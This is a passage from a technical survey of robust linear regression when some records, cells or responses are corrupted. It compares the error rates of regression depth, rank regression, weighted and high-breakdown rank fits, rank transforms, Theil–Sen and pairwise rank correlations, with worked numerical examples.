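The first term is the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate, but the second does not shrink. Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, proved that an estimator based on regression depth achieves this rate. For each candidate β and direction u, the estimator computes the share of records in which u′x and the residual y − x′β have the same sign. The depth of β is the smallest such share over all directions, and the estimate is the β with the greatest depth. At the true β, the residuals of genuine records are unrelated to the covariates, so the share is about one half in every direction. Because the shares depend only on signs, a fraction ε of bad records can change each share by only about ε, however great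 their leverage.

The two terms are equal when the number of bad records, εn, is about √(nd). With 10,000 records and 20 covariates, that is roughly 450 records. Below that number, corruption does not change the order of the best possible error. Gao also shows that correlations between the covariates do not affect the rate for prediction error. The error in the coefficients, however, grows when some combination of covariates hardly varies.

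Cellwise corruption calls for different estimators, because a few bad cells per column can leave most records partly false. One estimator in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (2025) estimates each coefficient β_j separately from the products x_j·y instead of using whole records. If the covariates are independent with mean zero and variance one, the average of these products equals β_j, so a robust average, such as a trimmed mean, can estimate it. If at most a fraction η of each column is bad, at most 2η of the products are. However, each product also contains the effects of all the other covariates, so the error depends on the size of the coefficients as well as on σ.

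### Corrupted responses are less harmful, up to a point

If the covariates are clean, an analyst can sometimes do better than σε. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, study an adversary who corrupts each response with probability ε and can tailor the false response to the record's covariates. For normal covariates, the best possible error is then

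σ(√(d/n) + ε / √log(nε²/d + e)),

where e is about 2.718. The second term now tends to zero as records accumulate, even if ε stays the same, but it does so very slowly. With one covariate and ε = 0.05, halving the second term from its value at 10,000 records takes about 240 million records.

Their estimator for a single covariate is median regression (least absolute deviations) restricted to records with |x| ≥ t. False responses shift the median response at a given x by an amount that depends on ε and σ but not on x. A shift of the same size in y changes the slope by less when x is large, just as a small error in height matters less to the gradient of a long ramp than to that of a short one. If n(t) records pass the cut-off, the error is of order

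(σ/t)(1/√n(t) + ε).

Raising the cut-off t reduces the harm from bad responses but leaves fewer records, so the best t rises slowly with the sample size. For example, with 5 percent of responses corrupted, the worst-case bias of ordinary median regression is about 0.053σ. Keeping only records with |x| ≥ 2 reduces it to 0.027σ but discards 95 percent of the data. If there were 10,000 records to begin with, this doubles the standard error to about 0.025σ.

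An adversary who can corrupt covariates can exploit this cut-off. Only 4.6 percent of genuine records have |x| ≥ 2, so if 5 percent of all records are planted and the adversary puts them all beyond the cut-off, they make up 54 percent of the records kept by the estimator, which was designed for clean covariates. More generally, the two-slopes construction needs a larger share of false records where |x| is large. An adversary who can set covariates can supply that larger share, but one who can corrupt only a share ε of the responses at each x cannot.

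If the share of corrupted responses is limited to ε only on average, rather than at each x, an adversary who chooses which records' responses to corrupt can again place the false ones where |x| is large. The error floor of σε then returns, even though every covariate is correct. *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems when malicious outliers* (2019) argued that clean covariates do not improve the optimal rate. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that its proof is wrong for the adversary it names, because the contamination it constructs also changes the distribution of the covariates. They show that its broader conclusion holds for an adversary who chooses the records.

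The easiest case is when the noise is corrupted independently of the covariates, such as when a faulty meter adds arbitrary amounts to randomly chosen bills. The rates in the table omit constants, and the third rate assumes normally distributed covariates.

| What the adversary controls | Best possible error | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates and responses in a share ε of records | σ(√(d/n) + ε) | Stays near σε |
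| Responses only, in records of the adversary's choice | σ(√(d/n) + ε) | Stays near σε |
| Responses only, at most a share ε at each covariate value | σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)) | Tends to zero very slowly |
| Noise only, independently of the covariates | σ√(d/n) / (1 − ε) | Tends to zero, even for ε above one half |

Heavier-tailed covariates make the third rate faster because more records lie far from the center, but they do not help against the adversary in the first row.

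### What fast algorithms can achieve

The one-covariate cut-off does not extend directly to many covariates because nearly all normal records then lie at about the same distance from the centre, √d, and a cut-off on that distance keeps almost everything or almost nothing. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead apply a cut-off separately in each direction u, using the records with large |u′x|, and combine the results through regression depth. This method achieves the faster rate but requires a search over all directions, which is infeasible when d is large.

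They also give two kinds of evidence that no efficient algorithm can replace this search. The first is a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which see no individual records and can only request population averages of chosen functions, each with a limited error. The bound shows how many requests such an algorithm needs or how precise the answers must be. The second is that no low-degree polynomial in the data can reliably distinguish a corrupted regression from pure noise, which researchers treat as a sign that no fast algorithm can. Neither proves impossibility, because some fast algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination, are outside the statistical query model.

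In this case, an algorithm that aims for an error of σδ, with δ well below ε, needs either exponentially many queries or queries so precise that answering them takes about d raised to a multiple of (ε/δ)² records. Reducing the error from σε to a third of σε multiplies that exponent by nine. The low-degree bound has the same form. A fast algorithm therefore probably cannot do better than a constant times σε, which ordinary median regression already achieves when the covariates are clean. So in high dimensions, clean covariates hardly lower the error an analyst can reach in practice, but they allow a simple method to reach it. When covariates can be corrupted, one planted record with extreme covariates can ruin median regression.

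A similar gap exists when responses are corrupted independently of the covariates. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies responses that are exactly right in a share α of records. About d/α records are enough to recover β in principle, but the best known fast algorithms need about d/α². When a tenth of the responses are right, these algorithms need 100 records per covariate instead of 10, constants aside. The paper's statistical query bound supports the dependence on 1/α² but not yet the full dependence on d.

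### When the covariates' correlations are unknown

Fast algorithms for corrupted covariates come close to the optimal rate if the analyst knows the covariance of the clean covariates. Usually the analyst must estimate it from the same corrupted data. The difficulty depends on the condition number κ, which is the largest variance of the covariates in any direction divided by the smallest. Two standardised covariates have κ = 4 if their correlation is 0.6, and κ = 199 if it is 0.99.

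With about d²/ε² records, polynomial-time algorithms achieve a prediction error of about σε·log(1/ε) whatever κ is. They can first estimate the covariance matrix robustly, which has about d²/2 separate entries, and then rescale the covariates so that κ is close to 1. Adil and colleagues ask what is possible with a number of records that grows only in proportion to d. For normal covariates, they prove that a fast algorithm needs about d/ε⁴ records, apart from logarithmic factors, to achieve an error of order

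σ√(εκ),

provided that εκ is below a small constant. The algorithm, from earlier work, alternates between fitting the regression and filtering out suspicious records. Their contribution is a proof that it needs fewer records than its inventors had shown.

Using fewer records weakens the error guarantee considerably. At ε = 0.01 and κ = 4, √(εκ) is 0.2, or 20 times ε. The record requirement d/ε⁴ is smaller than d²/ε² only when d exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 covariates at 1 percent corruption. These comparisons ignore constants and logarithms, and the algorithm with the newer guarantee also runs much faster.

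The condition number κ matters because a fast algorithm improves its estimate step by step, averaging over the records to choose the direction of each step. In a direction where the covariates hardly vary, the genuine records contribute little to this average, so a few bad records can outweigh them. A simple version of the method needs the corruption rate ε to be below about 1/κ². Measuring errors by their effect on predictions relaxes this limit to about 1/κ, but for two covariates with a correlation of 0.99, the corruption rate must still be below half a percent.

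Adil and colleagues give statistical query evidence that the error σ√(εκ) is close to the limit for fast methods with few records. Beating it by more than a constant factor takes either exponentially many queries or at least one query that needs about d² records to simulate. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) had established the corresponding result for κ close to 1, where the barrier is √ε. In both results, the number of records also includes a factor that shrinks exponentially in 1/ε, so the bounds are informative only when ε is at least of order 1/log d. They are of little use for a corruption rate of 1 percent in a data set of ordinary width.

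Their second lower bound, from low-degree polynomials, applies when εκ is large. It suggests that a fast algorithm needs at least about

min(dε²κ², d²ε²)

records to do much better than setting every coefficient to zero. With 10,000 covariates, κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, both terms equal one million, or 100 records per covariate. In the difficult case, the clean covariates hardly vary in one hidden direction, and this is the direction that matters for the response. The adversary adds records that vary widely in the same direction, so that the means, variances and correlations of the whole data set match those of covariates unrelated to the response. When κ is below √d, no known fast algorithm does well with as few records as this bound allows, so the true requirement may be higher.

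### Confidence intervals when the corruption rate is unknown

If the analyst knows ε, a confidence interval for a coefficient only has to be wide enough to allow for sampling error and the worst-case bias. But the analyst generally cannot learn ε from the data, and an interval calculated with too small a value may miss the true coefficient.

Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, solve this problem when the corruption affects only the noise and is independent of the covariates. With one covariate symmetric around zero, they test each candidate slope b by averaging x_i·sign(b·x_i − y_i) over the records. At the true slope, the sign depends only on the noise, so the average is close to zero whatever the distribution of the corrupted noise. The interval contains every b whose average is within a margin of order 1/√n that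 does not depend on ε. To test the slope of one covariate among several, the method first removes the influence of the others and replaces the sign with a smooth function. The interval's length is of order 1/(√n(1 − ε)), the same order as if ε were known, provided n is large compared with d²/(1 − ε)⁴.

In simulations with 20 covariates and up to 80 percent of the noise terms corrupted, the 95 percent intervals covered the true coefficient at least 95 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues applied a test based on the same method to housing prices in Boston. Of the eleven coefficients they report, eight were significant at the 5 percent level under OLS and six under the robust test. After they corrupted a tenth of the prices, four remained significant.

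These guarantees do not extend to corrupted covariates. Xie and colleagues prove that a clean data set with a true slope of 0 can have exactly the same distribution as one with a slope of 0.01 and a third of its records corrupted. An interval that is valid for both corruption rates must contain both slopes, so it cannot shrink to a point no matter how many records there are. The slope of 0.01 comes from a convenient choice of variances. If the genuine covariate and noise have standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.85 instead of 0.99 each, the same construction makes a slope of 0.42 indistinguishable from 0. Xie and colleagues also show that clean covariates are not enough to prevent this problem. If the corruption of the responses can depend on x, data with a slope of 0.07 and 40 percent corruption can look like clean data with a slope of 0.

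*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) shows that, even for the mean of normal data with known variance, the best confidence interval when ε is unknown must be exponentially wider than one that uses the true ε. If the data are clean, its length shrinks as 1/√log n instead of 1/√n. For 10,000 records, that is 0.33 instead of 0.01, apart from constants. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, find a similar widening for means of many variables, and give statistical query evidence that fast algorithms do worse still. They assume a known upper limit on ε of 5 percent. An analyst who can defend such a limit in a regression can build the interval as if the corruption rate were that high, but its width will then stay roughly proportional to the limit even if every record is correct.

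## Does ranking the residuals protect against corrupted covariates?

Rank regression limits the influence of a record with an extreme response, but not of one with extreme covariates. In OLS, a record's influence on the fit grows with its residual, whereas rank regression uses only the residual's rank among all the residuals. Both methods use the covariates' actual values.

### From residuals to ranks

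Jana Jurečková proposed the method in 1971. A year later Jaeckel, in *Estimating Regression Coefficients by Minimizing the Dispersion of the Residuals*, gave it the form that most software now uses. For any candidate coefficients b, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the residual e_i = y_i − x_i′b of every record.
2. Sort the residuals and give each its rank R_i, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest.
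3. Turn each rank into a score, a(R_i) = √12 × (R_i/(n + 1) − 1/2).
4. Multiply each residual by its score and add up the products: D(b) = Σ a(R_i) e_i.

The estimate is the b that minimizes D(b), the dispersion of the residuals. These equally spaced scores are called Wilcoxon scores. With five records, they are −1.15, −0.58, 0, 0.58 and 1.15. If the residuals are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 4, the residual of 4 has a score of 1.15, and it would have the same score if it were 4,000. In large samples, the scores range from about −1.73 to 1.73.

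The scores add up to zero, so adding a constant to every residual leaves D unchanged. The dispersion therefore cannot determine the model's constant term, and McKean (2004), in *Robust Analysis of Linear Models*, takes the median of the residuals for it afterwards. The function D is convex, so a computer can find its minimum without getting stuck in a false one. At the minimum, the coefficients solve

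Σ (x_i − x̄) a(R_i) = 0

as nearly as the jumps in the ranks allow, where x̄ is the average of the covariates. Jurečková's version starts from this equation and picks the b that brings the sums closest to zero. Jaeckel showed that the two versions agree in large samples.

The ranks disappear if the dispersion is written in terms of pairs of records:

D(b) = √3/(n + 1) × Σ |e_i − e_j|, summed over all pairs.

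For the five residuals above, both formulas give 9.24. Since e_i − e_j equals (y_i − y_j) − (x_i − x_j)′b, rank regression is least absolute deviations applied to the differences between records. Terpstra and McKean use this fact in *Rank-Based Analysis of Linear Models Using R* to compute rank fits with ordinary software for least absolute deviations. With a single covariate, the estimate is a weighted median of the slopes between pairs of points, with each slope weighted by the distance |x_i − x_j|. A planted record with an extreme covariate contributes n − 1 slopes, one for each other record, and all of them get very large weights.

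### Bounded in the response, unbounded in the covariates

McKean gives the influence function of the rank estimate for a bad record with covariates x, measured from their mean, and a residual e from the true line:

IF(x, e) = τ Σ⁻¹x × √12 (F(e) − 1/2).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the covariates, F(e) is the share of noise values below e, and τ is a constant that depends on the noise, about 1.02σ if it is normal. The influence function for OLS is Σ⁻¹x × e. Rank regression replaces the unbounded residual e with a quantity that never exceeds 1.77σ for normal noise. The other factor, Σ⁻¹x, is unbounded and appears in both formulas.

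Bad response values therefore do little harm. McKean describes an experiment in which 20 mice, half of them on a drug, had to keep a partly submerged wheel turning. One treated mouse's revolutions per minute were an extreme outlier. OLS estimated the drug's effect at 3.11 revolutions and rank regression at 0.50, which agrees with a plot of the data that shows little or no effect. With a single 0/1 covariate, the rank estimate is the median of the 100 differences between a treated and an untreated mouse, and one mouse affects only ten of them. *Rfit* (Kloke and McKean, 2012) fits a line to the number of telephone calls made in Belgium each year from 1950 to 1973. Six of the 24 values are in the wrong units. They visibly distort the OLS line but affect the rank fit much less.

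A corrupted covariate can still shift the rank estimate. When the earlier planted record, at (21.2, 21.2) with a response of zero, is added to 100 clean records with coefficients (2, 1), its residual of −63.6 gives it the lowest possible score. The influence function for rank regression predicts a shift of −1.77 × 21.2/100, or −0.38, in each coefficient. This slightly understates the shift. Minimising the expected dispersion, with normal covariates and noise, gives a shift of −0.45 and an estimate of (1.55, 0.55). For OLS, the same first-order approximation predicts −13.5, ten times the actual shift of −1.35, because it leaves out the planted record's own effect on Σ.

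So at this distance the record does a third as much damage to rank regression as to OLS, but the damage grows as the record moves out. Beyond about (32, 32), the second coefficient changes sign. At (40, 40), the estimate is (0.55, −0.45), which matches OLS to two decimal places. Least absolute deviations does better there, with (1.29, 0.29), because its influence function caps the residual's contribution at 1.25σ, compared with 1.77σ for rank regression. If the record moves out without limit, it forces the coefficients to satisfy whatever equation the adversary chose, as it does with OLS. The breakdown point of rank regression is therefore 1/n. Yu, Yao and Bai (2014), in *Robust Linear Regression*, rate it equal to OLS by this measure, although it resists bad responses much better.

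A covariate coded 0 or 1 cannot take extreme values, but false codes can still bias a rank fit. In the earlier example, where 1,000 of 11,000 diagnosis codes are false, OLS estimates the extra cost of the condition at about $2,730 instead of $3,000. If the remaining variation in costs is normal with a standard deviation of $1,000, rank regression gives about $2,830, because many of the falsely coded patients have unusually low residuals and ranking limits their influence. If the standard deviation is $10,000, rank regression also gives about $2,730, because a residual of −$2,700 is then ordinary and ranking does not limit the influence of records with ordinary residuals.

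### The price on clean data

For this partial protection, the analyst gives up very little precision. The efficiency of rank regression relative to OLS is

12σ² (∫f²)²,

where f is the density of the noise and σ² its variance. If the noise is normal, this equals 3/π, or about 0.955, so a rank fit to 100 records is about as precise as an OLS fit to 95 or 96. Mood, in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, calculated this figure in 1954 for the rank test that compares two groups, alongside 2/π for the test based on medians. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the rank test's efficiency never falls below 0.864, whatever the shape of the distribution. The exact bound is 108/125, and noise whose density is an upside-down parabola attains it. The same formula governs the regression estimate,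 so the bound applies there too.

Rank regression is more precise than least squares when the noise has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Its relative efficiency is 1.5 for double exponential noise. McKean reports 1.009 when 1 percent of otherwise normal noise has three times the usual standard deviation, and 1.37 when 10 percent does.

All of these figures assume that the covariates are correct, as does most recent work on the method. *Smoothed Rank-Based Regression Estimation Using Wilcoxon Score Functions* (Tasdan, 2026) replaces the ranks, which jump when two residuals change places, with a smooth approximation that is easier to minimise. The paper misprints the lower bound as 108/(125π), or 0.275, and states that normal noise attains it. Its efficiency formula also has 2 in place of √12. In its simulations, the smoothed method is about seven times as efficient as OLS for samples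 of 50 or more when a tenth of the noise terms have ten times the usual standard deviation. However, the simulated efficiency for normal noise is 0.82 to 0.86, which does not match the theoretical 0.955, and the simulations never corrupt a covariate. *R-Estimation with Right-Censored Data* (Satten, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends rank regression to survival times that are known only to exceed some value, which is also a problem with the response.

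### Errors in every covariate value

Random measurement error biases rank regression by practically the same amount as OLS. Jurečková, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Behavior of R-estimators under measurement errors*, studied records whose covariates all contain an independent error. If Q is the covariance matrix of the true covariates and V that of the errors, the bias is

−(Q + V)⁻¹Vβ,

which is the attenuation formula for OLS with any number of covariates. Neither the choice of scores nor the distribution of the noise in the response affects it. Their proof covers coefficients of about the same size as the sampling error, but their simulations show that the formula also works well for much larger ones. With a true slope of 2, a covariate spread evenly between −3 and 9, and a normal error with standard deviation 2, the formula predicts a bias of −0.5. The simulated bias was −0.46 with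 10 records and −0.49 with 1,000.

Their simulations also show that ranking the residuals removed the effect of extreme responses but not the effect of imprecise covariates. With 50 records and a measurement error of standard deviation 1, rank regression and OLS both had a bias of −0.145 when the noise in the response was double exponential. With Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the average error was −7.4 for OLS and −0.147 for rank regression.

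If no covariate affects the response, β is zero and so is the bias. A rank test of that hypothesis therefore keeps its false-alarm rate even when the measurements are poor, although it becomes less likely to detect a real effect. A test of a single coefficient loses this protection if another covariate affects the response, is measured with error and is correlated with the covariate being tested. The protection also requires measurement errors that are unrelated to the response. In the earlier example where an adversary shifts each x by 0.1 to match the sign of y, the OLS slope tends to 0.08 and the rank slope to about 0.09, although the true slope is zero. Rank regression also does not protect against the earlier attack on two nearly identical covariates, because that attack leaves the residuals unchanged.

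### Discounting unusual covariates

When only some records have bad covariates, the analyst can reduce the weight of every pair that contains a suspicious one. The estimate then minimises

Σ w_i w_j |e_i − e_j|, with w_i = min(1, c/d_i²),

where d_i is the distance of record i's covariates from the centre of the data, allowing for their spread and correlation. Leverage would be a poor measure of this distance, because planted records shift the mean and inflate the covariance matrix on which leverage depends. McKean uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) instead. This method looks for the half of the records whose covariates form the most compact cloud and measures distances from that cloud. For two covariates McKean's choice of c is 5.99, so the discount starts at a distance of about 2.4 standard deviations.

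The planted record at (21.2, 21.2) has a squared distance of about 900 and gets a weight of 0.007. Its effect on each coefficient falls from −0.45 to less than 0.01 in size. Moving the record farther out makes it less harmful, because its weight shrinks with the square of the distance while its pull before weighting grows only in proportion to the distance. The influence function is now bounded in every direction. The breakdown point also rises, but Yu and colleagues report that it is at most 0.2 for Naranjo and Hettmansperger's 1994 bounded-influence rank estimator.

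These weights do not depend on the response, so they discount a correct record as heavily as a false one with the same covariates. A correct record at (21.2, 21.2) would also get a weight of 0.007, however informative it was. McKean warns that the loss of efficiency can be severe.

McKean illustrates both sides with 47 stars from one cluster, using the logarithm of temperature to predict the logarithm of light intensity. Four of the stars are giants whose temperatures lie far from the rest. They pull the OLS line and the ordinary rank fit towards themselves, while the weighted fit follows the other 43 stars. But the giants are real stars, and an analyst might reasonably fit a curve to all 47. OLS and ordinary rank regression then follow the curvature, while the weighted fit misses it because it downweights the giants, the only stars that reveal it. Weights based on covariates alone can't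 show whether the giants are contamination or information, because that depends on the model.

### Weights that also use the residuals

Chang, McKean and colleagues (1999), in *High-Breakdown Rank Regression*, reduce this loss by discounting records that combine unusual covariates with a poor fit. Each pair of records gets its own weight. In the version that McKean describes, it is

b_ij = min{1, 4 × (σ̂/|r_i|) × (σ̂/|r_j|) × m_i m_j}, with m_i = min(1, 4/d_i²),

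where r_i is the record's residual from a preliminary fit and σ̂ is a robust estimate of the spread of those residuals. A small residual can make up for a large distance. If a record is paired with a central one whose residual is σ̂, it keeps its full weight up to a distance of 4 standard deviations when its own residual is σ̂, and up to 12.6 when its residual is a tenth of that. For the planted record at (21.2, 21.2), the weight of such a pair is about 0.0003. For a genuine record at the same place with a residual of σ̂, it is 0.018, which is 60 times as much but still far from full weight.

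The preliminary fit must also be robust. When OLS is fitted with the planted record at (212, 212) included, that record's residual is only −0.7, so starting from OLS would make it look trustworthy. Chang and colleagues' method usually starts from least trimmed squares (LTS), which minimises the sum of the smallest half of the squared residuals. If both LTS and the MCD can withstand nearly half the records being false, so can the final estimate, which then has a breakdown point of 50 percent. The final estimate's influence function is bounded and falls to zero for records far enough out.

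A robust starting estimate does not protect against corrupted covariates without suitable weights. *On the Iteratively Reweighted Rank Regression Estimator* examines a method that computes a rank fit by repeated weighted least squares, and finds that the method's influence function is unbounded even if the starting estimate's is bounded.

On the star data, the high-breakdown fit follows the main group of stars under a straight-line model and the curvature under a quadratic one. McKean suggests computing both this fit and the ordinary rank fit, then investigating the records where they disagree. For the straight line, a standardised measure of the difference between the two sets of coefficients is 109.9, against a benchmark of 0.34. The record-by-record version of the measure flags the four giants and two stars lying between them and the rest. For the quadratic model, the two fits agree to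 within the benchmark.

Croux, Van Aelst and Dehon (2003), in *Bounded Influence Regression Using High Breakdown Scatter Matrices*, tested the method on simulated samples of 100 records with four covariates. On clean data, it had the lowest mean squared error of the five robust methods, about a sixth that of the LTS fit it starts from. It was also far more stable than LTS in a separate test with 50 records and one covariate, where moving a single covariate value by at most 0.2 standard deviations never changed the slope by more than 0.08, compared with 0.69 for LTS. Chang and colleagues found it more efficient than rank regression with weights based only on the covariates, though ordinary rank regression remains the most efficient of the three on clean data.

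High-breakdown rank regression did much worse with corrupted covariates than a breakdown point of 50 percent might suggest. Croux and colleagues set all the true slopes to zero and replaced 10 or 20 of the 100 records with a tight cluster, with every covariate and the response close to 19.4. A fit that passes through this cluster has slopes of about 0.25 each. The rank regression had an average bias of 0.23 with 10 replaced records and 0.25 with 20, so the cluster almost completely determined its slopes.

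The LTS starting fit had nearly the same bias. Slopes of 0.25 raise the standard deviation of the uncorrupted records' residuals only from 1 to 1.12, and they let LTS fit up to 20 planted records almost perfectly. The planted records then have tiny residuals from the preliminary fit, which cancel much of the downweighting for their distance. A high breakdown point does not rule out a moderate bias like this one. But the bias was avoidable. An estimator that Croux and colleagues built from a robust covariance matrix of the covariates and the response together had a bias of at most 0.005 on the same data.

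The weights also depend on the MCD, which needs more than half of the rows to be clean. In the earlier example of cellwise corruption with 20 covariates, only 36 percent of the rows are clean, so the MCD's guarantee no longer applies. Diagnosis codes can also make the distances undefined. When fewer than half of the patients have a given code, the most compact half of the data can consist entirely of patients without it, and the code then has no variance in that half. An analyst could leave such columns out when calculating the distances, but then a false code would not affect its record's distance.

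## What is gained and lost by replacing covariates with their ranks?

Rank regression uses the covariates' actual values, so a single extreme value can still ruin its estimates. The rank transform, which W. J. Conover and Ronald Iman popularised around 1980, instead replaces each value with its position in the variable's sorted order and runs OLS on the positions. Tied values usually share the average of their positions. Some analysts rank only the covariates and leave the response in its own units.

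### Why ranks cap leverage

In a column of n records without ties, the ranks run from 1 to n whatever the values are. An altered value can move only within that range, and it shifts every other rank in its column by at most one. In a regression on a constant and one ranked covariate, the highest possible leverage is therefore

1/n + 3(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)),

or about 4/n. With 100 records that is 0.04.

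The earlier planted record, at (21.2, 21.2) with a response of zero, had a leverage of 0.90 among 100 clean records. Ranking the covariates reduces its leverage to about 0.07. If the covariates and the noise are normal, regressing the response's ranks on the covariates' ranks gives coefficients of about (0.80, 0.39) without the planted record and (0.78, 0.36) with it. Moving the record farther out does not change the fit, because it already has the top rank in both columns.

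The cap on leverage is much looser when covariates nearly duplicate each other. If the ranks of two covariates have a correlation of 0.99, a planted record with the top rank in one and the bottom rank in the other has a leverage of about 0.86 when added to 100 clean records. Neither rank is unusual on its own, but hardly any clean record combines them.

Ranks also remove any distortion that preserves the order of the values. If every applicant overstates income by 20 percent, or if richer applicants overstate it by more, the ranks stay the same. Cai and Zhang (2015), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Copula Regression*, use this property to fit regressions in which each variable is an increasing function of a normally distributed one. They estimate the correlations from ranks and match the performance of ordinary high-dimensional regression without knowing those functions.

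In *Gaussian Rank Correlation and Regression*, Amengual, Sentana and Tian (2020) regressed the returns of 2,463 American stocks in August 2007 on their cumulative returns from September 2006 to June 2007. The OLS slope was slightly negative, which suggests that past winners did worse. Without the five stocks that had gained more than 300 percent, the correlation was positive. A regression on ranks gave a positive slope even with all the stocks included. The five returns were not necessarily errors, so using ranks changed the question from how the returns are related to how their orderings are related.

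### How many bad records a rank correlation can withstand

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two columns of ranks. Without ties it is also the slope from regressing one column on the other. It equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a record's two ranks. Suppose that x and y put 100 records in exactly the same order, so the correlation is 1, and that an adversary changes the largest x into the smallest. That record's rank falls from 100 to 1, and the other 99 records each move up by one. The sum of squared differences is 99² + 99 = 9,900, and the correlation falls to 0.94. If x and y were both the integers from 1 to 100, lowering the same value without limit would take Pearson's correlation from 1 to −0.17.

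An adversary with more records does the most damage at the extremes. Express the ranks as numbers u between 0 and 1, and let the adversary reverse the x-values of the records in the top ε/2 and the bottom ε/2, so that u becomes 1 − u. In large samples Spearman's correlation is 1 minus six times the average of d². Here d is 2u − 1 for altered records and zero for the rest, which makes the average (1 − (1 − ε)³)/3. The correlation becomes

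2(1 − ε)³ − 1.

Kendall's correlation compares pairs of records. It is the share of pairs that x and y put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. After the reversal, a pair keeps its order only if both of its records are unaltered, because an altered record jumps over the whole middle group and two altered records change places. The share of pairs in the same order is therefore (1 − ε)², and the correlation becomes

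2(1 − ε)² − 1.

*Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2017) defines the breakdown value of a correlation as the smallest share of contamination that can make two perfectly related variables look unrelated or negatively related. The usual definition would not work because a correlation cannot go to infinity. The breakdown value is 20.6 percent for Spearman's correlation and 29.3 percent for Kendall's. With 10 percent of records altered, Spearman's correlation is 0.46 and Kendall's is 0.62.

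"Fast Robust Correlation for High-Dimensional Data" compares ranks with other transformations of the data. Normal scores replace each rank with the matching quantile of a normal distribution, so the largest of 100 values becomes about 2.3. The quadrant correlation keeps only whether a value is above or below the median. Wrapping, which the paper proposes, leaves values within 1.5 robust standard deviations of the centre unchanged, pulls those between 1.5 and 4 inwards, and moves anything beyond 4 to the centre. The paper's efficiency figures for these methods are for uncorrelated normal data.

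| Correlation computed from | Breakdown value | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original values (Pearson) | 0% | 100% |
| Normal scores | 12.4% | 100% |
| Ranks (Spearman) | 20.6% | 91.2% |
| Wrapped values | 25.1% | 89.0% |
| Signs (quadrant) | 50% | 40.5% |

Spearman's efficiency of 91.2 percent is the square of 95.5 percent, the efficiency when only the residuals are ranked. Ranking the covariate as well reduces efficiency by about the same amount again.

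### The Theil–Sen slope

With a single covariate, an analyst can get much of this protection and keep the original units. The Theil–Sen estimator, which Henri Theil proposed in 1950 and Pranab Sen extended in 1968, is the median slope of the lines through all pairs of records with different x-values. This slope also makes Kendall's correlation between x and the residuals about zero.

Theil–Sen weights all slopes equally, whereas rank regression gives more weight to slopes between distant x-values. A record planted among 100 clean ones adds 100 slopes to the existing 4,950, about 2 percent of the total, wherever it lies. If the covariate is standard normal and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the planted record can move the median slope by at most about 0.03σ, compared with a standard error of about 0.1σ on clean data.

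A slope between two records is reliable only if both are clean. The median of these slopes therefore stays bounded as long as (1 − ε)² is above one half, which means that less than 29.3 percent of the records are corrupted, the same limit as for Kendall's correlation. At lower corruption rates the bias is moderate. If 5 percent of the records are planted, it can reach 0.17σ, about twice the 0.08σ that no estimator can avoid.

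The efficiency for a normal covariate and normal noise is again 91.2 percent. However, the method does not extend well to many covariates. With 20 covariates and a constant, an exact fit needs 21 records instead of two. The share of 21-record groups with no bad record is (1 − ε)²¹, which falls below one half once ε exceeds 3.2 percent. There are also far too many groups to fit them all.

### Many covariates with single bad cells

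Rank correlations involve only two columns at a time, which is an advantage under cellwise corruption. In the earlier example with 20 covariates and 5 percent of cells corrupted, only 36 percent of rows are clean, but in any two given columns about 90 percent of records are, and adding more columns does not change that share. An analyst can use this in five steps:

1. Calculate Spearman's or Kendall's correlation for every pair of variables, including the response.
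2. Convert it to the scale of Pearson's correlation. For normal data, the conversion is 2 sin(πr/6) for a Spearman correlation r and sin(πr/2) for a Kendall correlation r.
3. Multiply by a robust measure of each variable's spread, such as the median absolute deviation from the median, to get covariances.
4. Repair the resulting matrix if it is not a possible covariance matrix.
5. Calculate the coefficients as Σ_xx⁻¹Σ_xy, where Σ_xx holds the covariances among the covariates and Σ_xy those between the covariates and the response.

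The repair is necessary because the analyst estimates each pair's correlation separately. If x₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with both x₂ and x₃, the correlation between x₂ and x₃ must be at least 0.62, but the separate estimates may give 0.5. A matrix of unconverted Spearman correlations never has this problem. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw do not convert, because the conversion in step 2 removes this guarantee. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix is a simple repair.

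The procedure is fast. In Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's timings with 1,000 records and 500 variables, computing the Spearman matrix took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 1,599 seconds for the row-based MCD.

It also avoids a limit on more conventional estimators. In most regression methods, adding x_i′b to every response adds exactly b to the estimated coefficients, and multiplying the responses by a constant multiplies the estimates by the same constant. *Cellwise Outliers* proves that an estimator with both properties has a cellwise breakdown point of at most about 1/(p + 1) for p covariates, or 4.8 percent for 20 covariates. The reason is that an adversary can change one cell in each row so that the row fits a false equation exactly. If the adversary spreads these changes evenly over the response and the p covariates, only 1/(p + 1) of each column is false, yet every row fits the false equation.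 Pairwise ranks do not have the first property, because the ranks of a sum cannot be determined from the ranks of its parts.

Loh and Tan (2015), in *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation*, prove how accurate the covariances are when the clean data are normal. With high probability, every entry of the matrix from step 3 is within a constant times

√(log p / n) + ε

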